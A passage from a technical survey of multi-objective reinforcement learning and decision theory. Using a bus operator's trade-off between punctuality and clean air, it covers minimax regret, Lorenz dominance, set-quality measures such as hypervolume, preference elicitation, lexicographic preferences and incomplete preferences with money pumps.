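3. The best reply to both threats together is to run B with probability 0.625 and C with probability 0.375. The regret is 0.375 in both cases.
4. The adversary has no answer that causes more regret, so this mixture is optimal.

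On random problems with three to seven states and five actions, this took roughly a tenth as long as their 2009 method, which used a mixed-integer program for the adversary's step.

Finding the undominated set now takes the most computing time. The set's size depends much more on the number of unknown reward parameters than on the number of states. In tests with 64 states, it contained an average of 2 policies with two parameters, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. The eight-parameter case took about 22 hours to compute.

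A small part of the set is usually enough. In problems with 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours, and each regret calculation then took less than half a second.

Regan and Boutilier also prove that if, for every admissible reward function, the best policy in the smaller set is within ε of the best policy overall, then the maximum regret of the policy we compute is within 2ε of the minimum. In fact, it is within ε. Comparing a policy only with those in the smaller set can underestimate its maximum regret by at most ε and never overestimates it. The policy we compute has the lowest estimate, which is no higher than the true minimum, so its true maximum regret is at most ε above that minimum.

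The 2010 method could not calculate ε as it ran. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier give an algorithm that can, by checking the corners where policies tie, much as optimistic linear support does. They also update the set of policies while the user is answering questions. Each answer rules out some reward functions, so some policies can no longer be the best. The program replaces these with new ones.

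They tested this on a model of a system that guides a person with dementia through a 14-step task, such as washing hands. The system can give increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver. The model had 12 unknown reward parameters, such as the penalty for an intrusive prompt, and the program kept less than 5% of the undominated policies at any time. With a fixed set of policies, the guaranteed maximum regret stopped falling at about 18% of its initial level. When the program updated the set, the regret fell to 20% after about 12 questions, and after about 60 the program had found a provably optimal policy. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) presents further algorithms for rewards that are sums of separate terms.

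#### Recent work

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) also aims at low regret under an unknown utility function, and distinguishes this from recovering the user's rewards. The dementia system, for example, can find the right policy long before anyone knows all 12 numbers. But the work may then have to start again if the system gains a new kind of prompt.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, August 2026) considers users who can prepare only a few policies in advance, but learn the true model shortly before they have to act. A rescue team, for example, can train for a few plans and pick one when it sees which roads are blocked. The candidate models form a finite list and may differ in both rewards and transition probabilities. Lutz and colleagues show that choosing deterministic, memoryless policies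 to minimize maximum regret is NP-hard, even if the user prepares only one, and give an algorithm that solves the problem exactly. In all their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. For the bus operator, preparing C as well as B reduces the maximum regret from 0.6 to zero.

Despite the hardness result, finding the minimax-regret policy is tractable if the user accepts randomized policies and the candidate models differ only in their rewards. The user can solve each model separately to find its best value, then solve a single linear program to find the policy.

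### When the user prefers equal results

The operator can sometimes do without a range for w if it knows something about the shape of its utility function. Suppose it considers punctuality and clean air equally important, measures them on comparable scales, and prefers a more even split of the same total. It can then compare policies using Lorenz dominance, which Perny and colleagues borrowed from the study of inequality.

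To apply it, sort each policy's scores from lowest to highest and add them up one at a time. With two objectives, this gives the lower score and the total:

| Policy | Value | Lower score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | 2 | 12 |
| B | (7, 7) | 7 | 14 |
| C | (2, 10) | 2 | 12 |
| D | (4, 8) | 4 | 12 |
| E | (6, 5) | 5 | 11 |

One policy Lorenz dominates another if its sums are at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. Policy B Lorenz dominates all the others, so it is the only one left.

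We can see why by giving the lower score a weight v and the higher score a weight 1 − v, where v is at least 0.5. Each policy's utility is then a straight line in v, so we only need to compare the policies at the two ends. At v = 1, utility is the lower score, and at v = 0.5, it is half the total. B has the higher utility at both ends, so it is better for every v. B is also better under any other utility function that increases in both scores, treats them symmetrically, and never falls when we move points from the higher score to the lower one without reversing their order.

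Some users care about balance but would not go this far. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) introduces a parameter λ for them. At λ = 1, we only sort each policy's scores before comparing them, which treats the objectives as interchangeable without favouring an even split. A and C then count as equally good, and only E is removed. Lowering λ removes more policies, until Lorenz dominance applies in full.

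This result depends heavily on the assumption that the scales are comparable. If the operator again multiplies punctuality by 60, B's value becomes (420, 7) and C's becomes (120, 10). Clean air is now the lower score for every policy, and punctuality makes up most of the total. Lorenz dominance then rules out only E, which Pareto dominance had already ruled out.

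## How is a set of policies judged, and how does a user choose from it?

Suppose the bus operator doesn't yet know how it will weigh punctuality against clean air, and asks two software companies for policies to choose from. One delivers A and B, the other A and C. Neither set is better for every user, because the first lacks C and the second lacks B. Researchers often face the same problem when they compare algorithms, because exact coverage sets can take too long to compute and different algorithms miss different policies. They therefore need a way to score a whole set.

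### Three measures that disagree

The most common measure is hypervolume. We choose a reference point that is worse than every policy. Each policy then covers a box, which contains every vector that is at least as high as the reference point and no higher than the policy's value. Hypervolume is the total volume of the boxes, counting overlaps once. With the reference point (0, 0), A covers 20, B covers 49 and their boxes share 14, so together they score 55. A and C together score 20 + 20 − 4 = 36.

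Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, argued that researchers should instead compare sets by what the user gets out of them. They proposed two measures for a set S:

- Expected utility is the average, over a probability distribution of utility functions u, of the highest u(**V**(π)) in S.
- Maximum utility loss is the largest gap, over all admissible u, between the best available utility and the best utility in S. This is like the maximum regret of a single policy, except that the user picks from S after learning u.

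If utility is a weighted sum and every weight w on punctuality from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the measures give:

| Set | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 55 | 7.56 | 3 |
| A, C | 36 | 8 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 61 | 8.125 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 63 | 8.125 | 0 |

The set of A and B scores better on hypervolume, but the set of A and C scores better on both utility measures. With A and B, a user who cares only about clean air gets 7 from B instead of 10 from C, a loss of 3. With A and C, a user whose utility is a weighted sum loses at most 1, at w = 0.5, where A and C each score 6 and B scores 7.

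Adding D raises the hypervolume by 2 but doesn't help a user whose utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues consider hypervolume inapplicable when utility is known to be linear. They also object that its values don't correspond to any real-world notion of utility, so a user can't tell how useful an increase is.

This second objection may be slightly too strong. Some users might need minimum levels of punctuality and clean air, and not care about anything beyond that. If both requirements are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, a set's hypervolume divided by 100 is the probability that at least one of its policies satisfies such a user. A and B satisfy 55% of these users, and A and C satisfy 36%. D adds the 2% who need clean air between 7 and 8 and punctuality between 2 and 4. Hypervolume is therefore an expected utility, but for a rather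 special population, and papers that report it rarely discuss whether their users belong to that population.

If one set of policies is better than another, it always has the larger hypervolume, given a suitable reference point. Better here means that for every policy in the other set, it has one that is at least as good on every objective, and that it also has a policy that nothing in the other set equals or dominates. According to *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026), hypervolume is the only common measure of a single set known to guarantee this. Expected utility over weighted sums doesn't, since adding D leaves that expected utility unchanged. But the guarantee doesn't help the operator with its two offers, because neither is better in this sense.

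### What the scores depend on

If we move the reference point to (−10, −10), A and B together score 325 and A and C together score 336, so the order reverses. The move adds many users whose requirement on one objective is so low that an extreme policy suits them.

Moving the reference point the other way can be worse. Researchers often start from the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each objective among the undominated policies. For the operator, the nadir point is (2, 2). With that as the reference point, A and C cover boxes of zero area, so together they score 0, while B alone scores 25.

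Many researchers avoid this by placing the reference point slightly beyond the nadir. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) moves it out by a tenth of each objective's range, which it estimates from randomly sampled solutions. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) instead takes its reference points from a discussion on GitHub. *APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator on four quality scores, uses the untrained model's performance as the reference point for its main results and a different point for its analysis of training. The authors explain this choice, but it means readers can't compare hypervolumes between the two parts of the paper.

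The reference point may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026), which compared optimisers in engineering design tools, found that moving the reference point barely changed their ranking. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between 0.94 and 0.97, so at least 97% of pairs kept their order if there were no ties. The ranking changed more, with τ between 0.69 and 0.85, when the authors scored only each optimiser's final set of solutions instead of everything it had found. This is only one comparison, on problems where the sets may have differed more in quality than in shape.

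Expected utility requires a distribution over utility functions, but no reference point. If w is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6, the set {A, B} has an expected utility of 7 and {A, C} has 6.4, so the order reverses again. Even with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, the result depends on the units. If we measure punctuality in minutes instead of hours, A is best for about 97% of weights, and since both sets contain A, their scores are almost identical. But the same change of units multiplies every hypervolume by 60, which preserves their order as long as we also convert the reference point.

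Maximum utility loss needs neither, but we have to know the best available utility for every admissible function. Hayes and colleagues suggest estimating this from the combined results of all the algorithms compared. This can underestimate the loss if every algorithm misses the same policy.

We can sometimes bound the loss without specifying the utility functions. Hayes and colleagues describe the additive ε-measure, the smallest ε such that for every policy on the Pareto front, some policy in the set is at most ε lower on each objective. For the set of A and B, ε is 3 because B is 3 below C on clean air. For the set of A and C, it is 5 because each is 5 below B on one objective. If changing every objective by at most ε never changes utility by more than Lε, the loss is at most Lε. For weighted sums L is 1, so the bounds are 3 and 5, while the actual losses are 3 and 1. No finite L exists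 for the operator with the licence.

### What recent papers report

Hypervolume is still the standard measure. *PA2D-MORL* and *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* combine it with sparsity, which is the squared gap between neighbouring values, summed over the objectives and averaged over the gaps. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with expected utility. *BEAVER* (2025), a set of test environments, and *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Multi-Echelon Supply Chain Optimisation* (2025), a supply-chain study, use all three. None of these papers lists maximum utility loss among its measures, although it is the only one of the four that would reveal when a set of policies serves a small group of users very badly.

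Researchers treat low sparsity as good because it gives the user finely graded options. But a set can also have low sparsity because it leaves out the extremes. B and D alone have a sparsity of 10, while A, B and C have 34, so B and D score better even though they are two similar policies and A, B and C form a complete convex coverage set. Sparsity is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure that penalises missing policies. It also depends on the units of the objectives.

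*PRISM* (2026) repeats the objection that hypervolume has no direct link to utility, but reports it anyway, along with expected utility. It also scores how well a set balances high expected returns against low variance, which matters if utility applies to each run. Chen and colleagues also compare two algorithms directly, using the share of weights for which a run from one is at least as good as a run from the other. This measure is easy to interpret but ignores the size of the differences, so an algorithm could score well by being slightly better for 90% of weights, even if it were far worse for the rest.

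Many recent methods train one neural network instead of producing a list of policies. The network takes the weights as an input and is supposed to follow a policy that suits them. We can calculate expected utility in two ways. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) uses the best policy in the set for each weight. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the policy that the network actually follows when it receives that weight.

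The difference can be large. Suppose a faulty network follows A when w is below 0.5 and C when it is above, which is the wrong way round. The hypervolume is still 36 and the first calculation still gives 8, but the second gives 4. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can score well on standard measures while ignoring the user's weights completely. The paper proposes also measuring the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on it, which would be negative for the faulty network. This is intended to complement the other measures, which are still needed because a network whose policies are all poor can respond to the weights in the right order.

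### Choosing by answering questions

Before the user picks a policy from the set, Hayes and colleagues recommend running each policy again to measure its value. A learning algorithm's own estimates can be noisy or biased, so the user may reject the best policy because its value was underestimated, or choose a worse one because its value was overestimated.

If the set is A, B and C and utility is a weighted sum, the operator's choice between B and C shows whether w is above or below 0.375. If the operator prefers C, no more questions are needed, because C is best whenever w is below 0.375. If it prefers B, it still has to compare B with A, which shows whether w is above or below 0.625. With more policies, we can sort them by the weights for which they are best and ask the operator to compare two neighbours in the middle. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining policies, so ten questions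 are enough for 1,000 policies.

This works only when there are two objectives, the utility function is a weighted sum, and the user never makes a mistake. One wrong answer at the start would permanently rule out the best policy.

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, use a model that allows for mistakes. When users compare two policies, they act as if they had added a random error to the utility of each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that they choose **x** over **y** is then

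Φ((u(**x**) − u(**y**)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An operator with w = 0.45 values B at 7 and C at 6.4. If σ is 0.5, it will choose B about 80% of the time.

Bayes' rule turns the operator's answers into probabilities. If every w is equally likely at first, the chance that C is better than B is 37.5%. It falls to about 5.6% after the operator answers "B" once, and to about 1.8% after it gives the same answer again. The second update assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful if the operator simply remembers its first answer. Asking about different pairs is probably more informative than repeating a question.

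Contradictory answers are useful too. If the operator says "B" once and "C" once, the most probable weights are near 0.375, where the two policies are worth about the same, so it matters little which one the operator gets.

Utility doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Zintgraf and colleagues model it with a Gaussian process, which estimates each vector's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate, and treats similar vectors as having similar utilities. The program next asks the user about the policy with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far, which favours policies whose estimated utility is high or very uncertain. It only asks about available policies, to avoid wasting questions and raising false hopes.

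A standard Gaussian process doesn't assume that more of each objective is better. The program therefore starts from a guess that utility is linear and all objectives matter equally. It also adds artificial comparisons in which every policy loses to an ideal point and beats a nadir point. In simulations, both additions helped at first, but keeping the linear guess throughout eventually made the results worse than having no guess, so the program drops it after the first few questions.

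### Pairs, rankings or clusters?

Zintgraf and colleagues compared several ways of asking users which policies they prefer. With pairwise questions, the user compares the current favourite with one new policy. With ranking, the user inserts each new policy into an ordered list of all earlier ones. With clustering, the user picks the best policy and sorts the others into groups, such as good and bad.

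They first tested these methods on simulated users with five objectives, whose utility functions were sums of S-shaped curves and cubic polynomials. Over 100 runs, pairwise questions led to lower utility than the other methods, both early on and at the end. Ranking generally did best, although its lead over clustering wasn't significant when the answers were very noisy. In this comparison, each new policy counted as one question, however long the user took to place it.

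The advantage disappeared when people had limited time to answer. In an experiment with 50 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, participants had one minute with each method to choose between job offers that differed in salary, probation time and days of working from home. They answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and reached similar utility with all three methods. More of them felt that the program understood their preferences when it asked about pairs, but they most often preferred ranking, and clustering was the least popular.

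However, the participants followed a written description of an imaginary person instead of their own preferences, so that the authors could calculate the right answer. The experiment therefore tests how well people can apply a trade-off described to them, which is presumably easier than discovering their own.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam did use their own judgement. The city had simulated 256 settings for its traffic lights in a busy area, scored on 11 objectives such as delays and queue lengths for different road users. Removing the dominated settings left 75. (If the objectives had been independent, at least 224 would be expected to survive, so they probably tend to rise and fall together.) The experts could stop whenever they were satisfied:

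| | Pairwise | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 22 questions, 4 min 6 s | 8 questions, 1 min 43 s |
| Expert 2 | 20 questions, 2 min 37 s | 12 questions, 6 min 14 s |

Each expert spent longer on whichever method came first, so the times are of little use for comparing the methods. Both experts preferred ranking. They chose the same setting when ranking but different settings when answering pairwise questions, so at least one expert ended up with a different policy depending on the method.

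This supports the objection that people answer inconsistently, but random error may not be the only cause. The method of asking may also push people towards certain policies, in which case more questions of the same kind would increase the program's confidence without improving its accuracy. With two experts and no known right answer, we can't tell which explanation is correct. A cautious operator could use two methods and look more closely if their results differ.

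### Learning the objectives themselves from comparisons

The methods so far use each policy's known score on every objective. When the objectives have no formula either, preference-based reinforcement learning shows people pairs of runs and fits a reward function to their choices, usually with a single reward rather than one per objective.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. For example, an operator might judge whether a robot grasped an object, and an engineer might judge the wear on its joints. The method then trains a set of policies for different weights on the teachers, and each user picks one. In simulated control tasks, it did better than the baselines, including methods that merged the feedback into one reward. The main version can be difficult to use in practice because it asks teachers to judge runs under trade-offs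 slightly different from their own and needs the teachers' weights as an input. *LEMUR* reports that the method also learns good compromises with ordinary comparisons.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) ask what one can learn from a single expert who may also call two runs equally good or incomparable. They use the answer "incomparable", which programs usually discard, as evidence that the objectives conflict.

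Let **δ** be the vector of differences between the two runs on the d objectives. The model gives each answer a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first run is better | half the sum of the entries of **δ** |
| The second run is better | minus half that sum |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | β + γ√d × (standard deviation of the entries of **δ**) |

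Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and that every run of a policy gives its average result. When B is compared with C, **δ** is (5, −3). The entries are far apart, and the expert answers "incomparable" with a probability of about 74%. When B is compared with E, **δ** is (1, 2), and the most likely answer is that B is better, with a probability of about 51%.

The expert's answers always determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine each one separately, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers equally well, because the scores depend only on the sum and the spread of **δ**. For example, (1, 0, −1) and (1.15, −0.58, −0.58) have the same sum and spread, apart from rounding, so the answers can't distinguish them.

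Drago and colleagues prove that the gap between the true and learned probabilities of the answers shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that each objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the program finds the best fit. They also show that no model with the properties they want makes the fitting problem convex, so a program may stop at a fit that is only locally best. This adds a term to the bound that doesn't shrink with more data and grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. For two objectives, they give an efficient way to find the best fit.

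Even if the program learns the answer probabilities perfectly, it may not find the whole front. With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weights on the learned objectives is also best for some weights on the true ones, but some policies that are best for weights on the true objectives may not be best for any weights on the learned ones. This can happen because the answers don't determine γ, so the program has to choose its value. If it sets γ to k times the true value, weights from 0 to 1 on the learned objectives correspond only to weights from 0.5 − 0.5/k to 0.5 + 0.5/k on the true ones. For the bus operator, setting γ to more than four times its true value would leave only B, since C is best only at weights of at most 0.375 and A only at weights of at least 0.625. With three objectives, some of the policies the program finds may not be on the true front. Another policy could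 beat them on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest objective's range.

These guarantees help the operator decide which policies are worth considering, but not which one to run, because "incomparable" indicates that there is a conflict but not how the expert would resolve it.

### Weights stated in advance

Asking users for their weights can produce misleading answers, because hypothetical trade-offs are hard to judge. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* gives the example of patients weighing a cure against its side effects. The weights users give may also mean something different in the program from what they intended.

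Programs often rescale each objective so that the worst available score is 0 and the best is 1, and the user then states how important each objective is on this scale. Suppose an operator values a point of punctuality and a point of clean air equally. With A, B and C available, both objectives range from 2 to 10, so equal weights are correct and B comes out best. If A is removed, punctuality ranges from 2 to 7 and clean air from 7 to 10, so the operator should raise the weight on punctuality to 0.625. If the operator keeps the weights equal, 5 points of punctuality will count the same as 3 points of clean air, and B and C will tie, even though the operator prefers B, which has an average score of 7 to C's 6.

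People do seem to make this mistake. In experiments published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of an attribute changed, which decision analysts call range insensitivity. This is a reason to ask "B or C?" instead, because that question shows the operator exactly what it would gain and lose. If a program needs weights, it should at least state the ranges and ask how much an improvement from the worst to the best score is worth.

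Engineers can have similar trouble when they set weights on a user's behalf. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of controllers that have to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. In the first, the engineers built both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. In the second, researchers examined the policies that several different utility functions led to, and found some that were better than the first study's. The engineers in the first study had never seen these alternatives, so they had no reason to suspect that better policies existed.

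## Must preferences over objectives form a utility function at all?

A program that asks users to compare policies assumes that "B or C?" has a right answer, even if users sometimes get it wrong. But the committee weighing a faster train against a beautiful view might be unable to answer because its members haven't yet worked out their utility function. Or their preferences may be incomplete, so that they don't rank the two plans at all and there is no utility function to learn.

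A user can also rank every pair of policies and still have no utility function, for example when one objective has absolute priority.

### When one objective always comes first

Suppose the bus operator gives clean air absolute priority and uses punctuality only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The operator ranks the five policies by clean air alone, as C, D, B, E, A.

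A utility function that is a weighted sum, M × clean air + punctuality, can reproduce this ranking. D has one more point of clean air than B but three fewer of punctuality, so M has to be above 3 for D to rank higher. No other pair needs a larger M. With M = 4, the policies score 42, 36, 35, 26 and 18, in the right order. For any finite set of policies, M is large enough if it exceeds the largest difference in punctuality divided by the smallest non-zero difference in clean air.

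Once the operator can use mixtures, there is no smallest difference in air quality. If it draws A with probability 0.374 and C otherwise, the average result is (4.992, 7.008). The air is 0.008 points cleaner than under B, so the operator prefers this mixture to B, although it is about two points less punctual. M must therefore exceed 251. If the probability of A is 0.3749, M must exceed 2,501, and the required M grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.375.

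Rodriguez-Soto illustrates the failure with three actions that earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first objective has priority. He attributes the failure to mixtures of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but any weight above 0.5 on the first objective ranks those mixtures correctly. The weighted sum fails only when the mixtures also include (1, 1).

More complicated formulas fail too. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no real-valued function can represent lexicographic preferences on a continuum. For the bus operator, the argument goes as follows:

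1. Suppose some function u represents the operator's preferences. Take any level of clean air between 2 and 10. By mixing A, B and C, the operator can combine this level with at least two different levels of punctuality. For example, at a clean air level of 7, B gives a punctuality of 7, and a mixture of A and C gives 5.
2. The more punctual option has the higher utility, so there is an interval between the two utilities.
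3. Intervals for different levels of clean air cannot overlap, because every option with cleaner air has a higher utility than every option with dirtier air.
4. Each interval contains a fraction, and no two intervals share one. There must therefore be at least as many fractions as levels of clean air between 2 and 10.
5. This is impossible. One can list all fractions one after another, but no list contains every real number between 2 and 10.

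It is doubtful whether anyone should have such preferences. The operator would give up two points of punctuality for a billionth of a point of clean air, and punctuality would matter only when policies tied exactly on clean air, which is rare. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) raises a similar objection to refusing any risk of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar. He shows that people with such preferences will pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. He concedes that this may be less clearly irrational than paying for something one could have kept for free.

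People who say that one objective comes first may mean only that it has priority up to a threshold, as clean air does for the operator with the licence. A utility function can represent this preference, for example punctuality plus a bonus of 100 if clean air is at least 8.

Treating small differences as ties causes more trouble, because it can make preferences circular. Suppose the operator ignores differences of up to two points in clean air. It then prefers D to C and B to D, because the preferred policy in each pair is more punctual. But it prefers C to B, because C scores three points higher on clean air. None of the three policies is best, since the operator prefers another policy to each of them.

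### Sharing only the best policies

To act well, the operator needs to know which policy is best, but not how the others rank. Rodriguez-Soto therefore proposed a weaker requirement in July 2026. He calls a utility function quasi-representative of a user's preferences at a given state if both have exactly the same best policies there. When clean air comes first, C is the best policy, even if the operator can use mixtures. C is also the only best policy under every weighted sum that puts less than 0.375 of the weight on punctuality. The operator can therefore find C with such a sum, although no utility function reproduces the operator's whole ranking.

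In a finite MDP, a large enough weight on the main objective always works in this way if utility applies to averages. This is because the attainable averages form a solid with finitely many corners, so there is a smallest non-zero difference between corners. The designer may not know in advance how large the weight must be. Rodriguez-Soto also defines an approximate version, in which the best policy under the utility function only has to come close in value to the policy the user would choose.

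He proved that a quasi-representative utility function exists whenever preferences are complete and transitive, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms also require, and there is a best policy at each state under consideration.

If the preferences concern average results (SER), the proof constructs the function directly. The best value vector at each state gets a positive number, which is higher the more the user likes that vector, and every other vector gets 0. As with the reward that makes D the unique best policy, one must already know the answer to write this function down.

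Rodriguez-Soto also states the theorem for individual runs (ESR), but the three conditions are not enough in that case. In his proof, he chooses the expected utility of each distribution of returns separately. ESR doesn't allow this, because the expected utility of a mixture must be the average of its members' expected utilities.

For example, suppose an agent can earn (1, 0) or (0, 1), which means giving a prize to one of two people. The user thinks a fair coin toss is the best way to decide, and likes a policy less the further its odds are from even. This user's preferences meet all three conditions. If the agent chooses (1, 0) with probability p, its expected utility is

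p u(1, 0) + (1 − p) u(0, 1).

A fair toss maximizes expected utility only if u(1, 0) = u(0, 1), and in that case every other policy is equally good. So no utility function makes the fair toss the only best policy. The user's preferences violate the independence axiom, which the theorem doesn't require.

### When the user does not rank two policies

Without completeness, it may be unclear even which policies are best. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for this case. He considered completeness the most questionable of their axioms, even as an ideal. His theory still has a utility function, and if the user prefers X to Y, then X has the higher expected utility. But X can also have the higher expected utility when the user has no preference between the two.

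One theorem in the paper was false as stated. Aumann (1964) published a correction under the same title, showing that the theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of an assumption similar to continuity.

A set of utility functions can describe the preferences in both directions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that if preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

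X is at least as good as Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in 𝒰.

Dubra and colleagues assume that the possible results form a compact space, which is true of any closed and bounded range of return vectors. They also prove that the set of utility functions is unique in a well-defined sense.

The mathematics is the same as for a partly known utility function. With a weight w on punctuality between 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the operator again does not rank B against C. But if the utility function is unknown, one value of w is correct and we don't know which, whereas if the preferences are incomplete, the whole range describes the operator and no single value in it is correct.

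In the second case, asking more questions may not settle the choice between B and C. An operator who has to answer may pick one arbitrarily, and a program that assumes there is a true w will wrongly treat the answer as evidence about w. This could also explain why the Amsterdam traffic experts answered inconsistently.

Regret is also harder to interpret. If the operator chooses B, we can say how much utility it loses compared with C at w = 0.3, but not that this is a loss under the operator's true utility function. Similarly, a prior over w can no longer express a belief about which weight is correct, though one could still use it as a rule for choosing.

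The two readings can disagree about which policies to keep. Suppose w can be anything from 0 to 1. D is not the best policy at any of these weights, so if one of them is correct, the operator can do better than D once it knows which. But if the operator's preferences are incomplete, choosing D goes against none of them, because none of the other four policies is better than D at every weight. The operator does prefer an even random mixture of B and C to D, so the disagreement matters only if it won't randomize.

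### Equal, unknown or incomparable?

If the operator has no preference between B and C, it may consider them equally good. We can test this by improving C slightly, say by raising its punctuality from 2 to 2.1. If the operator considers B and C equally good, it should prefer the improved C to B. If it still has no preference, it did not consider them equally good.

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay from February 2023, illustrates this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not settle that choice, but adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would settle the choice between them.

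No single utility function fits a pattern like this. *Why Not Subagents?* uses pizza toppings to show that treating a lack of preference as equal utility leads to a contradiction. B would have the same utility as both C and the improved C, so those two would have equal utility, although the improved C is clearly better. A set of utility functions avoids this contradiction. With w between 0.3 and 0.5, C's punctuality has to rise above 4, more than double its present level, before C is better than B at every weight.

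This small-improvement argument is the usual reason for thinking that reasonable preferences can be incomplete, but it isn't conclusive. It assumes a form of transitivity: any option better than C is also better than every option exactly as good as C. Someone more confident in completeness than in transitivity can conclude instead that the operator's preferences are not transitive.

The test also can't distinguish incomplete preferences from ignorance of one's own preferences. An operator who has a true weight between 0.3 and 0.5, but doesn't know its exact value, might give the same answers as an operator whose preferences are incomplete.

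Gustafsson draws the distinction in principle by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. An operator that has never thought about B and C may therefore have a preference between them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. It has a gap only if it would still not rank them after comparing them. On this view, completeness does not require anyone to have already compared every pair of policies.

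*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) describes two standard interpretations of a person's reluctance to rank a career in law against one as a clarinettist. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or they may be indeterminate, meaning that it is unsettled which preferences the person has.

Philosophers also disagree about what a gap means when it concerns how good the options are, not just what someone prefers. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The mark of incommensurability, he says, is that a small improvement to one option does not make it better than the other. In his view, such options cannot be compared, and reason does not determine which to choose.

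Ruth Chang argues that such options can be comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. To apply her argument to the buses, we start with a policy that is clearly worse than B, such as (2, 5), and improve its clean air in tiny steps until it becomes C. It seems implausible that one tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So B and C are comparable, and if neither is better and they are not equally good, they must be on a par.

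Critics can reply that this resembles the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, in which a series of harmless-looking steps also leads to a false conclusion. With the operator's set of utility functions, B is better at every weight until the other policy's clean air passes a sharp boundary at about 9.14, beyond which the two are unranked. But the mathematics is the same whether we call unranked policies incommensurable or on a par, so it can't settle the dispute.

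Gaps also raise a problem about gambles. Suppose a fair coin toss determined which of two sealed software packages contains B and which contains C. The seller then adds 0.1 points of punctuality to whatever is in the left package. The left package now has the higher expected utility at every weight, for example 7.33 against 7.3 at w = 0.3, so the representation by Dubra and colleagues implies that the operator prefers it. But the operator also knows that, however the coin landed, it would not prefer the left package's contents if it opened both.

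*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the operator should still prefer the left package, because it gives the same chances of better outcomes. It rejects the rival principle that a person need not prefer either gamble when neither can lead to an outcome they like less than the other's.

### A money pump with bus policies

The best-known argument that rational preferences must be complete is that gaps make an agent exploitable. Let C⁻ be a slightly less punctual copy of C:

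| Policy | Value | Utility at w = 0.3 | Utility at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (7, 7) | 7 | 7 |
| C | (2, 10) | 7.6 | 6 |
| C⁻ | (1.9, 10) | 7.57 | 5.95 |

The operator prefers C to C⁻, but does not rank either of them against B. Suppose it is running C when a software company makes two offers:

1. The company offers to replace C with B. The operator doesn't prefer C to B, so it may accept.
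2. The company offers to replace B with C⁻. The operator doesn't prefer B to C⁻, so it may accept again.

It now has C⁻, although it could have kept C. If each new copy loses another 0.1 points of punctuality, the company can do this nineteen times. The twentieth copy would have value (0, 10), which is never better than B and usually worse, so the operator would refuse it. An operator with a single weight does not have this problem. If it considered B and C equally good, it would refuse C⁻ the first time.

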